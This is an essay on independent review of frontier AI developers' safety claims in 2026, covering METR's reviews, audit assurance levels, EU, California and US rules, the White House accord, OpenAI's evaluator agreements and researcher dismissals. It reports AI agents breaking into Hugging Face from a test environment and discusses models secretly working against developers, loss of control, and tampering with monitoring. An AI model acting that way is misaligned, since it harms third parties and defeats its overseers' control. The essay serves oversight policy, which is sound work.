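In all three reviews, METR started from Anthropic's account of the dangers. It could object that something was missing, but Anthropic had already decided which claims to make and what evidence to present. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had also started from the developer's document.

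METR wrote the risk assessment itself for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start operating outside their developers' control. METR considered what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

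The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning, and examine confidential evidence about how the companies control them. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed in the public version, but they had no editorial control over that version, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026). METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

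Asking four companies the same questions makes them easier to compare than when each company chooses its own claims. METR could also choose how to collect evidence. It surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI at work, more than 20 times as many people as Anthropic had asked about Opus 4.6. But METR's doubts about how well people judge AI's effect on their work apply to its own survey too, despite the larger sample.

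Having the reviewer write the assessment also has disadvantages. If METR writes the report, the company doesn't have to explain why it considers its own risk acceptable, and someone else has to check METR's reasoning. When Anthropic writes the report, it publicly commits to claims that outsiders can check, and METR found the miscounted answer by checking one of them. The two kinds of assessment therefore work best together.

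### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that it did so because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Thezvi noted at the time that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review.

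METR reviewed the report's sections on automated research and misalignment, but not its section on chemical and biological weapons. That section discloses an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, which affected about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure. METR hadn't reviewed the corresponding sections in February either. It says it lacks expertise in such weapons, so Anthropic would need a different reviewer for them.

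Under its July policy, Anthropic generally aims to have outsiders review its risk reports. For models that cross the automated research threshold, it commits to a review by at least one disinterested outside expert. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. If it relied on another staff survey for that decision, a poorly designed question could wrongly place a model below the threshold and exempt it from the review most likely to find the fault. Outside reviewers should therefore also check decisions that a model is below the threshold, as METR did for Opus 4.6.

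## What reviewers may see, which standards they apply and what their verdict changes

METR found the miscounted survey answer only because Anthropic had agreed to answer its questions. Outside reviewers mostly depend on agreements like this, which they negotiate with one developer at a time. In 2026, governments and developers began to write common rules for outside review. So far the rules mainly cover access, and much less what standard a reviewer should apply or what happens after a bad verdict.

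### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit can't support the same conclusion as a three-year one. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers can tell what kind of audit they are reading.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of one system through an API, and some internal information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; a company that doesn't do what its documents describe |
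| 2, moderate | Months; part of the system's inner workings, samples of training logs, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; favourable test results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the samples; systems nobody disclosed |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
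| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

An audit's level limits what the auditor can conclude. After a level 1 audit, an auditor might write that they found no evidence in three weeks of tests that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After a level 2 audit, they might write that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure.

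Neither statement covers the whole company. Suppose an auditor examines Larch's public model with the filter on, while Larch's engineers use an unfiltered version that can change the company's code. A favourable verdict on the public model would be accurate, but it would apply only to the safer of the two versions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

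They also estimate, very roughly, that level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 costs $1 million or more, and higher levels cost several million dollars a year. The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so a level 2 auditor couldn't normally run a trial of that size and would have to rely on trials that somebody else had paid for.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses to show an auditor something without good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as auditors in other fields do. Otherwise a company would benefit most from refusing where its evidence is weakest.

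### Checking a rule and judging an argument

Suppose a standard requires Larch's filter to block at least 99% of an agreed set of 1,000 attacks. The auditor runs the attacks, counts 992 blocked, and passes the filter. A second auditor should get nearly the same result. It is much harder to judge whether 99% is enough to keep the risk acceptable, because that depends on how many people will attack, how often they will try, and what they could do after one success. Competent reviewers can disagree about all of these. METR's reviews of Anthropic required this harder kind of judgment, since METR was assessing whether an argument was convincing.

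A fixed standard makes companies easier to compare and gives a friendly auditor less room to be generous. But a company can meet a poor standard without becoming safer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

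According to Brundage and colleagues, no widely accepted standard for auditing frontier AI is detailed enough to use in this way. Without one, an auditor can still usefully check whether a company followed its own policy, but a company with a lax policy passes more easily than one with a strict policy.

Alternatively, the auditor can write the criteria. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors do this before seeing any results, so that they can't adjust the criteria to fit the results. Two auditors could still choose very different criteria, and a company could hire the less demanding one.

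An auditor can also judge the developer's argument directly, as METR did. All of these approaches are legitimate, but readers learn almost nothing from "an independent auditor found no major problems" unless the auditor says which one they used. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. I expect agreement to be high for rule-checking and fairly low for judging arguments, and it would be useful to know how low.

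### What the law requires

The European Commission's code of practice has the most detailed rules. Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent evaluators must test a model for each large-scale risk before release, unless the model counts as similar to an accepted one. The developer must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time.

The other exception applies when a developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It may then go ahead without outside tests, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that offered unattractive terms might find nobody, so the EU's AI Office should check the terms offered as well as the length of the search.

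Measure 3.5 covers the period after release. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, to the reasoning both versions write out. It may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. METR had no such protection in 2026, when Anthropic could veto publication of two of its reviews.

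California relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as an attempt to produce evidence for later policy. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. That verification requires people who can do the work, not just published documents. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

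SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and New York (the RAISE Act). Brundage and colleagues found that existing regulation generally contains few substantive safety standards. It mostly just requires companies to have a safety policy, so an auditor who checks legal compliance may again be checking a company against its own rules.

Under the federal executive order of June 2026, companies may voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, just over the 20 considered appropriate for most tests under the EU code, while 14 days contain 10.

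The order doesn't authorise licensing or permit requirements, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports. Officials may have powers under other laws, but a bad result under the order doesn't by itself stop a release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) adds that a classified process determines which models the order covers. In August, Semafor's *white house silent on public release of its ai framework* reported that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the framework for these reviews. An outsider who hears that the government tested a model may therefore be unable to find out what the tests were for.

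| | What the developer discloses | Who reviews | What a bad result does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | An almost unredacted report to the AI Office, and sometimes a public summary | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The developer must take it into account, but decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Its safety framework and the evidence behind its practices | The company, with government bodies able to verify its claims | It adds to the evidence for enforcement and later policy |
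| US order of June 2026 | The model itself, if the company volunteers it | The federal government | Nothing automatic |

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its four layers of control, each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks this independently, and an independent board committee oversees all of it. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

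The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, as Stan reports, the White House published these:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that checks how safe its models are | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum company standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
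| Aim to hold a compliance review by an independent committee of the board | 31 January 2027 |

The White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* shows that the word "aim" applies only to the board meeting.

Oddly, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will presumably use. The board committee could then meet on the day those standards take effect, when there would be little compliance to review. The timing may just reflect how quickly everyone wanted to start, and a sensible auditor could use the month to comment on the draft standards. But a board review in January wouldn't be evidence that the controls work.

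Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. None of the dated commitments requires an auditor to finish by a particular day or publish anything, and none requires a company to delay a release until the audit is complete. A company could meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract for a short level 1 audit of one well-behaved model.

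### A standards body for the industry

The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had already been planning a more formal standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working on it, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). They modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's planned name and reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

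Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). In late September the authority was still only a plan, and none of the accord's December deadlines depends on it.

Companies have the expertise to write detailed standards quickly, and even a mediocre common standard would help auditors more than six private ones. But the largest developers might write rules that they already meet and that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

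Brundage and colleagues propose a different body, to supervise the auditors. They model it on the board that oversees American financial auditors, which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would inspect audits, for example by having a second auditor repeat one with the same access, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards, and people from outside both AI and auditing would have significant representation on its board. The two proposals are compatible, and the second addresses auditors who are too lenient with their clients, a problem the companies' own authority would probably leave alone.

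### The dispute at OpenAI

An auditor at level 2 or above has to interview staff, because documents often don't show how people actually make decisions. In October 2026, three dismissals at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees can talk to outsiders.

The previous summer, OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records about its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, and Mikita Balesni also worked on it. OpenAI dismissed both of them and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, around the start of October.

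The researchers' account appears in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about the declining ability to monitor models' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

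OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a public statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it described a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' published letter. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

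Outsiders can't tell from the public record who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and employers often have good reasons to keep such evidence private. The researchers can describe what OpenAI told them but can't show what its investigation found. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, its remaining staff may now be less willing to tell an evaluator anything they aren't sure they may share. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi expected less trust and more guarded speech whoever was right.

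The EU code might not have helped. Measure 3.5 protects the outside evaluators from retaliation, and Measure 8.3 lists protection for staff who inform public authorities as one sign of a healthy company. Neither plainly covers an employee who talks to a private evaluator. A contract between the company and the evaluator could fill this gap by listing what staff may discuss.

### What OpenAI's reviewers may see and publish

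On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

Apollo's review is the most detailed. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to work secretly against their developers and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. They can see unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. On this one subject, their access resembles level 2. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results).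 This is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Altman pledged access like an employee's, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of that. The assessors can't read the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is a large part of an auditor's usual work. All three dismissed researchers objected that these conditions make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. Still, these are first engagements, OpenAI chose credible organisations, and no law forced it to let them in.

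OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

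This rule has some justification, since an employee may be mistaken or describing only one team. The right to report a refusal also makes it harder for OpenAI to suppress a finding without anyone noticing. But readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and might never learn what. Transluce's terms are stricter in one respect, because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

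### Who pays and who chooses

Under both the EU code and the accord, the developer chooses its reviewer. The code requires the developer to explain the choice, and its definition of independence rules out financial dependence on the developer. The code doesn't specify how much income from one developer counts as dependence.

Other industries often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. An evaluator that earned all its money equally from the accord's six signatories would get about 17% from each, over both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. They also want to replace payment by the audited company no later than level 3. Making the fee independent of the result isn't enough, because an auditor may still worry about the next contract.

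Letting developers choose their reviewers can do as much damage as letting them pay those reviewers. Suppose any competent reviewer has an 80% chance of rejecting a particular dangerous model. If Larch must accept the first reviewer's verdict, the model has a 20% chance of approval. If Larch can approach three reviewers in turn and keep rejections private, the chance that at least one approves rises to about 49%, assuming their mistakes are independent. Announcing every review when it begins, as METR did, removes most of this advantage.

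The field is also small, and many people in it know each other. Three of the four organisations that OpenAI chose (Apollo, METR and Transluce) employed people who co-wrote the audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues. One person who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. According to a report cited by thezvi, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

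None of this shows that anyone gave a biased verdict. But strict rules on conflicts of interest, such as a long ban on auditing former employers, would exclude many of the people who understand the systems. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees may do narrow technical work on an audit, but the lead auditor may not hold a direct stake in the company.

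### After a negative review

If a reviewer concludes that Larch's new model is too dangerous to release, in most cases Larch still decides whether to release it. Measure 4.2 of the EU code allows a developer to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but the developer determines whether they are. The AI Office normally receives the negative report along with the developer's own, so Larch would have to defend its decision to an authority that had read the objection. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, so the objection at least reaches people above the managers who want to launch. The committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes the problems.

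Authorities can also act after an incident. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can punish a company and deter others, but it comes too late to prevent the harm that prompted it.

For this reason, some people want outsiders to have the power to stop a release in advance. A developer gets most of the profit from a release while other people bear much of the risk, so the developer may overrule a sound objection when a competitor is about to launch. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in June that the government needs the power to block systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*).

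Giving reviewers a veto can do more good than harm even if most of the releases they block are acceptable. Suppose companies propose 200 releases, of which 10 are too dangerous. A reviewer correctly objects to 8 of those and wrongly objects to 19 of the other 190. With a veto, 19 of the reviewer's 27 blocks would be mistakes. The veto would still be worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 2.4 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one, and the ratio is far higher for a model that might help cause mass deaths.

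The stronger objection is that a veto would change how companies and reviewers behave. A company that chooses its own reviewer would have much more reason to choose a lenient one and less reason to volunteer awkward facts. METR's reviews depended heavily on facts that Anthropic volunteered. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who have far less money than AI companies, may already turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. A reviewer whose veto cost a client billions would have more reason to fear being sued.

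Giving the veto to a government avoids some of these problems but creates the risk that officials could use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology raised this concern when warning against giving any administration "arbitrary power over whether, when and how models are released" (in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*). Jain was also concerned that a secret procedure would make this easier.

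Giving reviewers the power to delay a release seems easier to defend than giving them a permanent veto. A reviewer's serious objection could pause the release for a few weeks while a public authority decided whether it should go ahead, publishing its reasons and allowing an appeal. The case for this power is strongest when the model's weights will be downloadable and weakest for a small update that the company could withdraw the same day. The authority would still need a standard for its decisions, and companies might time their launches around the possible delay.

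Even a perfect veto over release would come too late to prevent some harms. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from inside a test environment, before their release was under consideration. To prevent that kind of harm, a reviewer would need the power to object to training and internal use. Today's rules leave those decisions to the developer even more firmly than decisions about release.
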